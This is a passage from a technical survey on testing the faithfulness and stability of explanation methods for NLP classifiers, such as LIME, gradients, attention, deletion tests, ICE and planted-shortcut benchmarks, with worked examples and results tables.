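| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear model fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The network outperforms an ordinary linear model because it captures patterns that no linear model can represent. These patterns are small enough that an explanation can miss them and still reach an $R^2$ of 0.92. The comparison between the two linear models is less interesting because ordinary least squares finds the best linear fit to the costs in its training data, so we would expect a linear model fitted to anything else to do worse.

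The linear model was meant to explain the network, not insurance costs, and 0.92 accurately measures how well it imitates the network on this data. But the linear model doesn't show users what the network learned that a simpler model could not.

Good agreement on familiar data can also disappear on new data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested at most ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the transformer has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

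The researchers then simplified the attention in the second layer. In one version, they kept only a few dimensions of the vectors that determine where the model attends, choosing those that captured the most variation in 1,000 training strings. Four dimensions were enough for the simplified model to make nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the simplified model often disagreed with the original, which still made almost no errors, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

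Studying a different simplification would instead lead someone to overestimate the model. This version gave all the attention to the single highest-scoring position, and it matched the original well except on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% of the brackets right.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified vectors keep coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones. The coarse features are enough for familiar strings. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might preserve more features, but it could still lose one that varies little, even if the model depends on it.

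Transformers trained on Java code showed a similar problem. Simplified attention heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. With one head simplified, the model matched the original's predictions on 75% of such names in Java, but on as few as 61% in a new language. On Java code with deeper nesting than in training, however, there was no noticeable gap. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the results don't establish how large the problem is in a modern language model. But they do show that fidelity on test data may not carry over to unfamiliar texts.

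Han and colleagues show that eight common methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and several based on gradients, all fit a simple model to a complex one and differ only in the neighbourhood of inputs they use and how they measure error. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any simple model of the given type can achieve. They prove that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$.

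When the review classifier is explained by a weighted sum, $d$ is 1/3. The best sum has this worst error and gives a weight of 2/3 to "good" and 1/3 each to "not" and "bad". LIME's sum has a worst error of 0.57, on texts with "not" and "bad" but no "good".

The theorem's proof finds an input that the explanation gets wrong and builds a neighbourhood around it, but users may have no interest in that neighbourhood. An experiment in the same paper gives more practical evidence, although it used tables of numbers instead of text. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 facts and tested how well each method identified the facts that mattered least. Which methods looked faithful depended largely on how the test changed those facts. LIME and Kernel SHAP were among the best when the test replaced them with zero, while two gradient methods, plain gradients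 and SmoothGrad, were best when it added small random amounts to them.

### How far explanations move under small edits

LIME's explanations vary even when the input text stays the same. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) compared explanations based on 5,000 altered versions of a text with explanations of the same predictions based on other numbers of versions, from 1,000 to 7,000. The average similarity was 84% for short descriptions of medical symptoms and 71.5% for film reviews, which are much longer.

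They then searched for edits that would change the explanation as much as possible. Their program replaced words with near-synonyms, left the highest-scoring words alone and required the predicted class to stay the same. It could change up to a tenth of the words, or three words in a short text. In one description of symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh place in the explanation.

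The table gives the average share of the top words that stayed in the explanation for three classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The researchers counted the top five words for film reviews, three for symptoms and two for tweets.

| Texts | LIME's own variation | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82–83% | 72–75% |
| Symptoms | 76–88% | 67–74% |
| Tweets | 87–93% | 71–78% |

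The edits clearly made a difference, but for film reviews LIME's own variation accounts for more than half of the change. The edits were the most damaging ones the program could find, so the figures don't describe what happens when someone rewords a text for ordinary reasons.

Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, looked for the smallest number of edits that would change an explanation by a given amount. Sometimes one edit was enough, as when changing "really sick" to "truly sick" lowered the similarity between the explanations to 49%. Some other edits changed the text's meaning, such as replacing "knees" with "hips" in a description of a rash, or "pain relievers" with "agony relievers". If an explanation changes after edits like these, it may reflect a real change in meaning.

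A similarity of 49% may also be less bad than it sounds. The measure was rank-biased overlap, which compares the top of two ranked lists at every depth and, with the setting used here, gives half the weight to the first word. Swapping only the top two words lowers the similarity to about 50%, even if their scores were almost equal.

### When the measure exaggerates the change

Other similarity measures can exaggerate instability far more. Jaccard similarity, for example, treats a word and its synonym as completely different. If an edit replaces three of an explanation's six words with synonyms, the explanations before and after the edit share three of nine distinct words, so the similarity is 0.33 even if every score stays the same.

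Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, measured how much this matters. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered the similarity between explanations to 50% or less, then rescored the successful attacks, counting synonyms as partial matches. These are the success rates for DistilBERT on symptom descriptions, with 50 texts per measure.

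| Similarity measure | Synonyms count as different | Synonyms count as partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, most weight on the top words | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, weight spread more evenly | 8% | 0% |

The same explanation method looks very unstable by one measure and fairly stable by another. The result for Kendall's tau is an artefact of how this paper defines it. The standard version counts pairs of words whose order has reversed, but the paper's formula counts positions where the two lists have different words. Moving the last word to the front therefore counts as a change at every position, even though the other words keep their order.

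The second column probably overstates LIME's stability somewhat, because the researchers searched for edits that would do well under the original measures and only afterwards allowed for synonyms. A search aimed at the new measures could have found more successful attacks.

Ordinary rewording seems to change the explanation much less. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored each word by deleting it and measuring the fall in the model's confidence. They then altered the texts at random and checked whether the top-scoring word changed. Across all types of alteration, it changed in 47% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa and in 12.5% for four larger language models from the Qwen and Llama families. Most of the changes came from typing errors, missing words and shuffled words. When they replaced words with synonyms, or translated the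 text into German and back, the top word changed in only 2% to 3% of cases for both groups of models.

The larger models may look more stable than they are. If several words tie for the highest score, the method picks one by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. In the long review, where no single deletion changes the output, every word scores zero and this rule would always select the first word, giving a very stable but worthless explanation. A language model that is almost certain of its answer could produce similar near-ties. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on texts whose predicted label stayed the same, but this doesn't rule out the problem.

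Redundant text can also make explanations look stable. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that rankings from attention and deletion-based scores stayed steady when prompts contained redundant material, but the scores split importance among the redundant parts.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, add that an explanation can be faithful and stable but still trivial, because it can have both properties without giving the user any new information about the model. Developers can also build a model so that its explanations hide what the model uses to make its predictions.

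## Deleting or keeping the highlighted words

A heatmap of attention weights or gradients can be tested by deleting the highlighted words from the text, or deleting everything else, and seeing how the model's output changes. Its fidelity can't be measured because it makes no predictions of its own.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, defined the two standard measures of this kind. Both apply to a rationale, a selected set of input words offered as the reason for a prediction. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted label for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. Then

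$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text without the rationale. Both numbers are falls in probability, so a good rationale has a high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, a low sufficiency. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a review is positive. If its probability drops to 0.30 without the rationale and to 0.85 with only the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. Either number can be negative, which means that the model became more confident after losing words.

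These formulas apply to rationales, so word scores must first be converted into them. DeYoung and colleagues do this by selecting the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, then average the results. The table gives some of their figures for a BERT-based model on film reviews and on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against source texts.

| Source of the word scores | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | FEVER, comprehensiveness | FEVER, sufficiency |
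|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

The last row, which uses random scores, gives a baseline for the others. On FEVER, attention has a sufficiency of 0.122, but random scores do equally well. Attention matched the human marks on film reviews better than LIME did, although LIME did better on both deletion tests.

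### What each test checks

The review classifier returns 1 (positive) for the long review with "good", "not" and "bad" once each. We can calculate both measures for any rationale.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0 | 0 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0 | 0 |
| "good" and "not" | 0 | 1 |
| "good", "not" and "bad" | 0 | 1 |
| only "not" | 1 | 0 |
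| the whole review | 0 | 1 |

The rationale "good" has the best possible sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is 0, the same as that of a word the classifier ignores. Both scores are correct, because "good" is enough for the prediction but not necessary. Anchors may also be sufficient but not necessary, which would explain why deleting them from film reviews barely changed DistilBERT's confidence.

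All three words together pass both tests. So do "good" and "not" without "bad", because deleting "not" is enough to disable the pair "not" and "bad", even though the classifier treats those two words identically. A rationale can therefore score perfectly on both tests and still omit a word that the classifier uses. The whole review also passes, so comparisons between methods have to fix the number of highlighted words.

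### A proof that the tests can disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that these two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and that both can disagree with a third measure called infidelity. Infidelity applies to word scores. If someone deletes a set of words $D$, the scores predict that the output will fall by their sum, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

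$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\Big(\sum_{j\in D}\phi_j-\big(m(x)-m(x\setminus D)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the score of word $j$. The proof uses an input with four features, which we can think of as four words. The model's score for the full text is 20, and deleting one word lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the word. The infidelity test uses these single deletions, while the other two tests use each explanation's top two words.

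| Word scores | Top two words | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The scores in the first row exactly predict the effect of deleting any one word, but words 1 and 2 have the worst sufficiency because the model's score is only 1 when they are kept alone. Words 3 and 4 have the highest comprehensiveness because deleting them leaves only words 1 and 2.

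The proof shows that such reversals are possible, not that they are common, but the review classifier produces one without contrived numbers. Deleting any single word from the long review leaves the classifier's output unchanged. A blank heatmap, which scores every word at zero, therefore gets a perfect infidelity score on single deletions, while LIME's word scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 do not.

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreements to three choices involved in every test of this type. The first is the comparisons, which are the altered texts given to the model. The second is the assessment, which is the rule for which responses count in the explanation's favour, such as a large fall, a small fall or a fall of the predicted size. The third is the aggregation, which combines the results into one number, usually an average but sometimes a correlation. They rewrote eight published tests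 in this form. Tests that retrain the model do not fit this scheme.

They argue that no choice is right for every purpose, because a highlighted set of words could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. Which meaning applies depends on what the explanation is for.

Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A missed payment adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to the short history and heavy credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payment and the inquiries. If the record of heavy credit use is a mistake, correcting it would lower the score by 4 points,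 but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Deleting one factor at a time would work better for finding errors here. It would fail when either of two factors is enough for the penalty, because deleting one would change nothing.

### Texts unlike any in training

All these tests run the model on damaged text, so a fall in its score may reflect the damage more than the loss of the particular words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found this usual statement of the problem too weak. They point out that, for a single trained model, deleting the words must have caused the fall because nothing else changed.

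Their own argument is that a model's response to damaged text can depend largely on the random numbers it started from and on settings such as the learning rate. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains its predictions by replacing the word with a mask symbol. Every altered input is then the same lone mask, which the model never saw during this training, so the starting numbers and settings largely determine its output. The explanation depends on that output, although a reader expects it to show what the model learned from the data.

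How words are removed makes a considerable difference to a model's accuracy. Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in five ways and measured how much accuracy the models lost. Accuracy fell least when they replaced a word with a mask symbol or blocked the network's attention to it. Replacing word vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask symbol did. Deleting words outright lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. Averaging over plausible replacements written by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

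Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange an altered sentence is. A replacement word can introduce false evidence, which lowers accuracy even if the sentence is ordinary.

### Training the model on damaged text

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to add a copy of every text to the training data, with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random and its label unchanged. This lowered the models' accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with words removed.

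Training on damaged text also made many explanations look worse. The researchers tried random rationales for each text and kept whichever did best on the test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness of the best rationale fell from 56 points to 32 when the model had trained on damaged text. A model that has never seen damaged text is easily pushed to extreme probabilities, so a search can find words whose removal has a large effect. Some of the apparent quality of explanations for ordinary models is therefore an artefact of this sensitivity.

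With about 1,000 runs of the model for each explanation, this random search had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons and than Anchors in all ten. The comparison favoured random search because it optimises sufficiency directly, while Anchors looks for words that are enough to preserve the prediction across many altered texts. Still, direct search works better for someone who only wants a few words that preserve the prediction when all the others are removed.

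Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this kind of training to any amount of masking. They left half of each training batch intact and masked a random share of the words, from none to all, in each text of the other half. To check that this worked, they compared the network's internal values on the test's masked texts with those on randomly masked texts from a separate validation set. Across 16 datasets, methods that score words by masking them became consistently more faithful, because the masked texts now resembled the model's training data.

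The drawback is that the model must be trained this way before it is used. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes an existing model on altered inputs and tests the fine-tuned model. This makes the test usable on more models, but the fine-tuned model may not use words exactly as the original did.

### Retraining after every deletion

In an older remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), researchers delete the supposedly important words from the whole dataset, train a new model on what is left, and check whether it does worse than a model trained after random deletions. Because the new model was trained on text with words missing, its errors should come from the missing information.

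Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, showed how redundant words make this test unreliable. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful explanation might highlight "great". A new model trained with "great" masked can still learn the sentiment from "liked", so its accuracy stays high and the explanation looks unfaithful. The same problem arises with "good" in the review classifier, because a new model can use "not" and "bad" instead.

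Their solution is to recompute the word scores after each round of masking. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should highlight "liked", and the next round masks that too. On a dataset of long medical records, gradients passed the test only with this correction.

The 2021 study compared four ways of scoring words on eight datasets with two kinds of network, and none was consistently the most faithful. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to grade methods for each model and task. Integrated Gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, and its results rarely justified the extra computation.

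The 2023 paper lists serious problems with retraining. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it can leak the correct label, presumably because the pattern of masks reveals it. Most importantly, it tests new models rather than the one being explained. The 2023 method keeps the repeated rescoring but drops the retraining.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Some recent tests treat each word's score, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word, and average over many random draws instead of choosing a fixed set of words. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, uses these "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness because earlier work found that removing words outright gave inaccurate results.

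Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that the soft tests favor methods that give every word a high score. Such methods keep more of the text, and so preserve more of the output, whether or not they rank the words well. With a Llama model, which is decoder-only (it writes text one token at a time, like most large language models), random scores kept 80 words of a film review on average, while several gradient-based methods kept about 20. Random scores then beat every method on soft sufficiency except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words.

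They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Two words with scores of 0.81 and 0.09 have an average score of 0.45. Taking square roots ($\alpha=0.5$) gives 0.9 and 0.3, with an average of 0.6. The ranking of the words is unchanged, but the test now keeps 60% of them on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 5% to 95%, so that the test keeps the same amount of text for every method.

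After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency result for both models tested, as they should. But for each model, three of the eight real methods did no better than random scores on comprehensiveness. On short film-review sentences, most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

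The test still removes words by setting their vectors to zero, which was one of the more damaging options in Hase and colleagues' comparison. Using equal amounts of text makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the altered text is still abnormal.

### ICE and the 50 random word sets

Basu and Chakraborty's *ICE* (2026), short for Intervention-Consistent Explanation, leaves the model unchanged and instead compares each rationale with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens from the same text. Because the random sets are tested on damaged text too, a rationale gets no credit for damage that any set of words would cause. The method runs the whole comparison with each of two ways of altering the text, which the paper calls operators.

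One operator deletes every word outside the rationale. The other, retrieval infill, filters out words that indicate a label, then replaces the words outside the rationale with random ones from other texts in the dataset. Without the filter, an infilled "good" would make the review classifier predict positive whatever the rationale was. LIME-LLM also refills gaps, but it uses a language model to write words that fit the sentence.

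ICE measures how much of the original signal survives:

$$\text{NSR}=\frac{s(\text{altered text})-s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{original text})-s(\text{empty text})}$$

NSR stands for normalized score retention, and $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. An NSR of 1 means the rationale preserves the whole signal, and 0 means $s$ is no higher than with no text.

The paper's example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model classifies as positive with a score of 0.78. The score for an empty text is 0.50. The rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive".

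| | Deletion | Infilling |
|---|---|---|
| Altered text | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| NSR | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Random sets beaten | 46 of 50 (92%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

The same two words preserve 79% of the signal under one operator and 39% under the other. Basu and Chakraborty call the result "faithful" under deletion and "weakly faithful" under infilling, although their scale counts any win rate above 60% as faithful. One short text is also weak evidence, so the useful results are averages over many texts. Under the paper's formula, beating 46 of 50 sets gives a p-value of 5/51, or about 0.10, and beating 34 gives 17/51, or 0.33.

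Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets, using 500 texts from each dataset and the top 20% of tokens as the rationale. For attention scores, switching the operator moved the average win rate across 55%, their threshold for positive evidence, in five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Infilling |
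|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, short film reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek, short film reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |

The 44-point gap in the first row is the largest and isn't typical. Switching operators there would change the conclusion from a confident endorsement of the explanations to a warning against them. On the three datasets of short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in two thirds of cases, and the median gap was only 1.7 points. On long reviews, infilling usually gave the higher rate, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little of it intact. For Qwen on the sentence pairs, the two operators gave 77.3% and 77.5%, and this agreement is much stronger evidence than either figure alone.

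Across both gradient and attention explanations, 18 of 56 combinations had a win rate below 50% in the deletion test. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations worse than random. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often put the highest score on an opening word such as "a" and ignored the adjectives. But nine of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, and the paper gives margins of error of about five points for similar figures, so those nine could be no worse than random.

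Ties also count as losses. For the review classifier, the rationale "not" has an NSR of 0, as does nearly every other single word, so its win rate against the random sets would be 0%. This makes the rationale look far worse than chance, although it scores the same as nearly all the alternatives. Exact ties should be much rarer with a real network's probabilities.

The rationale "good" would rightly outperform nearly all the alternatives, but NSR measures only what happens when the rationale is kept. It would not show that "not" and "bad" also produce the answer. ICE improves the sufficiency test but does not replace the comprehensiveness test.

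For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates on the sentence pairs with how well the rationales matched words that people had marked. They found no detectable correlation, with every coefficient between −0.04 and 0.04. Samples of 351 to 493 texts would usually have revealed a correlation of about 0.14, so a weak link remains possible on this dataset, but not a strong one. A method that matches human marks better may therefore be no more faithful.

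The ICE paper overstates its novelty in one respect, since DeYoung and colleagues had already reported random scores for reference. ICE's contribution is to make that comparison text by text, with a significance test and a second operator. Infilling doesn't produce natural text either, as "gorgeous a seductive an" shows. When the operators agree, the result at least doesn't depend on one way of damaging the text.

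### When the model answers from memory

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to using these tests on large language models. Such a model may ignore the text in its prompt and answer from what it learned in training. It may still predict a sentiment when every sentiment word has been deleted, or answer a question when the answer is no longer in the passage. Their paper is about explanations that language models write themselves, but the objection applies equally to heatmaps.

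*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests attribution methods by removing the sentences that each method picked out as the source of a statement in a generated biography. Removing them had a limited effect for all the methods, which the researchers attribute to models writing plausible text from memory.

Suppose a model answers "Houston" with a probability of 0.95 when its prompt contains a singer's biography, and 0.90 when the biography is missing. Deleting any rationale will then probably lower the probability by no more than about 0.05. If the model ignored the biography, this small drop is the right result, because no sentence in the biography caused the answer and an explanation that highlights one is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged prediction can be evidence that the explanation is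 unfaithful.

But the model may have read "Houston" in the biography and fallen back on memory only when the sentence was deleted. Memory would then be a backup, as "not" and "bad" are for the review classifier when "good" is deleted. Comprehensiveness would be close to zero even though the answer originally came from the highlighted sentence. Deletion alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the model never used the biography. Changing "Houston" to "Dallas" would be more informative, because an answer of "Dallas" would show that the model does read the passage.

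Memory distorts the sufficiency test in the opposite direction. If the model outputs "Houston" regardless of its input, any rationale preserves the answer, and even a heatmap of random words gets a perfect score. ICE reveals this by comparing the rationale with random sets, which score just as well.

Despite this objection, the tests correctly measure how the output changes when words are removed, but low comprehensiveness doesn't prove that the model ignored those words. Running the model on an empty text first shows how much the full text changes the score. In the "Houston" example the difference is only 0.05, so a chance fluctuation of 0.02 in the altered text's score would shift NSR by 0.4, and any ranking of explanations for that answer would mean little. When a review moves a classifier's score from 0.50 to 0.95, the text clearly matters, and the test is still worth using even though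 the model may remember other reviews.

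## Testing explanations against known answers and new inputs

When deleting words lowers a model's score, researchers still don't know which words a perfect explanation would have highlighted. They can get around this by building texts in which they already know, or can reasonably assume, which words matter. Lopardo and Garreau did this with logistic models, whose coefficients are visible, but a neural network needs a different approach. Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's next answer, since someone who understands why it gave one answer should be better at predicting another.

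### Spliced documents and verb agreement

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled sentences from many newsgroup posts and joined them ten at a time. If a network classifies one of these hybrid documents as electronics, the evidence is probably in the sentences that came from electronics posts, so an explanation scores a hit if its top word is in one of them. They did the same with Yelp reviews. Each sentence stays intact, but the document makes no sense.

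This test doesn't rely on people to mark the relevant words, since they can be wrong about which words a network uses. For example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in electronics posts. A network could easily learn it as a sign of electronics, but the person who marked the relevant words in one of those posts didn't mark the name.

Another test used networks that read a sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb is singular or plural. For "the link provided by the editor above", followed by "encourages", the explanation should give the highest score to the subject, "link".

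Two of the methods pass the class score backwards through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution, and DeepLIFT does the same for the difference between the class score and the score for a blank input. LIMSSE, the researchers' variant of LIME, fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs on 3,000 snippets of one to six consecutive words. The table gives the share of hits for the LSTM, and the verb test includes only correct predictions.

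| Method | Newsgroups | Yelp | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 83% | 93% | 67% |
| LRP | 79% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepLIFT | 78% | 94% | 85% |
| Murdoch and Szlam's decomposition | 77% | 92% | 86% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 54% | 85% | 79% |
| Gradient size | 25% | 67% | 63% |
| Random word | 22% | 70% | 27% |

LIMSSE did best on newsgroups, but on verb agreement it barely beat always choosing the last word before the verb, which scored 66%. A six-word snippet often can't contain both the subject and the end of a long phrase that follows it. Poerner and colleagues recommend LRP and DeepLIFT for tasks like this. They advise against Murdoch and Szlam's decomposition despite its good results here, because it misses information that travels through the gates and did worse on some other networks. They did not test the original LIME.

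The answer key has errors. A positive review may contain negative sentences, and in "few if any events in history", "few" isn't a noun but is still a sensible clue that the verb is plural. Poerner and colleagues argue that the scores still allow comparisons between methods. That seems right for large gaps, but a method could score slightly lower because it correctly picks words like "few".

### Planting the important words

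Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted the important words themselves to be more certain which words an explanation should identify. They invented tokens that never occur in the original texts, inserted them into copies of training examples and set the labels to match. Adding these copies made the training sets 20% larger. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, the token counted only if another special token was present, much as "bad" counts for the review classifier only alongside "not". In the last version, the order of two tokens determined the label.

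Before testing any explanations, they checked that the models had learned these shortcuts. On new texts with planted tokens, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time on the same texts, which is chance, so the rest of the text did not help predict the label.

An explanation's precision was the share of planted tokens among its top-ranked words, using the top word for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. These results are for short film reviews, and LIME used 3,000 altered texts per explanation.

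| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The best method for one network can work poorly for the other. Gradient size was almost perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it typically found only one token of each pair. LIME was more consistent on these reviews, but on toxic comments its precision for BERT fell to 0.59 when the shortcut depended on context.

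A method's settings affected the results almost as much as the choice of method. Integrated Gradients compares the text with a neutral starting input, which consists of mask symbols in the BERT figures above. Replacing these with padding symbols lowered the method's precision on ordered pairs from 0.71 to 0.14. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences mean little, but this drop is large.

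Gradient size was the worst method in the hybrid-document test but the best one for BERT in this one. This is partly because the networks differed. Poerner and colleagues tested no transformers, and gradient size also did badly on the LSTM with planted tokens. The texts probably matter too. A hybrid document contains evidence for several competing labels, and gradient size doesn't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. That limitation matters less with a planted shortcut, which is much stronger than everything else in the text.

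High precision also doesn't mean the scores describe how the words combine. LIME would have perfect precision on the review classifier, even though no weighted sum can match the classifier.

### Is a planted word too easy?

An explanation method could find a made-up token that determines the label by itself and still fail on an ordinary review, where the model may combine dozens of weak clues. Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a method that misses such an obvious cause is unlikely to find subtle ones in the same network.

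Real models do learn similar shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues cite work showing that BERT classifiers largely ignore the rest of a film review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". They claim only that their test suits a developer looking for simple word patterns, and the objection matters little for that purpose.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, considered the earlier planted shortcuts extreme and used a subtler one. They trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. About 0.3% of the training reviews contained either name. They swapped the names into test reviews and measured accuracy.

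| Test reviews | Original actor | "Positive" actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

The names clearly affected the model, but it still correctly classified 54% of positive reviews that mentioned the "negative" actor, so it was also using the rest of the text. This makes the test more realistic but the correct explanation less certain. In some reviews another word may matter more than the name, and an explanation that ranked the name second would then be right. At a frequency of 1%, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor, so the correct explanation is clear again, but the original objection also applies again.

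Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the effect to a few attention heads in the later layers, which detected the name and pushed the output towards a label. The researchers recorded what the "negative" name contributed along this route, then inserted it while the model processed the same reviews with a neutral name. This reproduced 11.0 of the 19.5 percentage points by which the name lowered accuracy on positive reviews. An answer key could therefore cover part of how the model uses a word as well as which word it uses.

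### Predicting the answer to a changed text

One test that needs no answer key is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. For the long review with "good", "not" and "bad", suppose one person has LIME's scores, its intercept and a cut-off of 0.5, and another has only the anchor "good".

| Change to the review | Classifier | Prediction from LIME | Prediction from the anchor |
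|---|---|---|---|
| delete "not" | positive | positive | positive |
| delete "good" | positive | negative | don't know |
| delete "good" and "not" | negative | negative | don't know |

The person with LIME's scores gets two out of three predictions right. The person with the anchor makes only one prediction, which is right, so their accuracy is 100% if the test allows "don't know" for the other two. If the test requires an answer every time, they must guess the other two by coin flip and would get two out of three right on average, the same as with LIME.

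In their 2018 user study, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict the outputs of models that judged people's incomes, predicted rearrests and answered questions about two pictures. Students could answer "I don't know". None of the tasks was text classification. The table shows the share of cases in which students made a prediction after seeing one explanation, followed by the share of those predictions that were right.

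| Task | LIME, answered | LIME, right | Anchors, answered | Anchors, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 89% | 68% | 43% | 100% |
| Rearrest | 55% | 98% | 25% | 98% |
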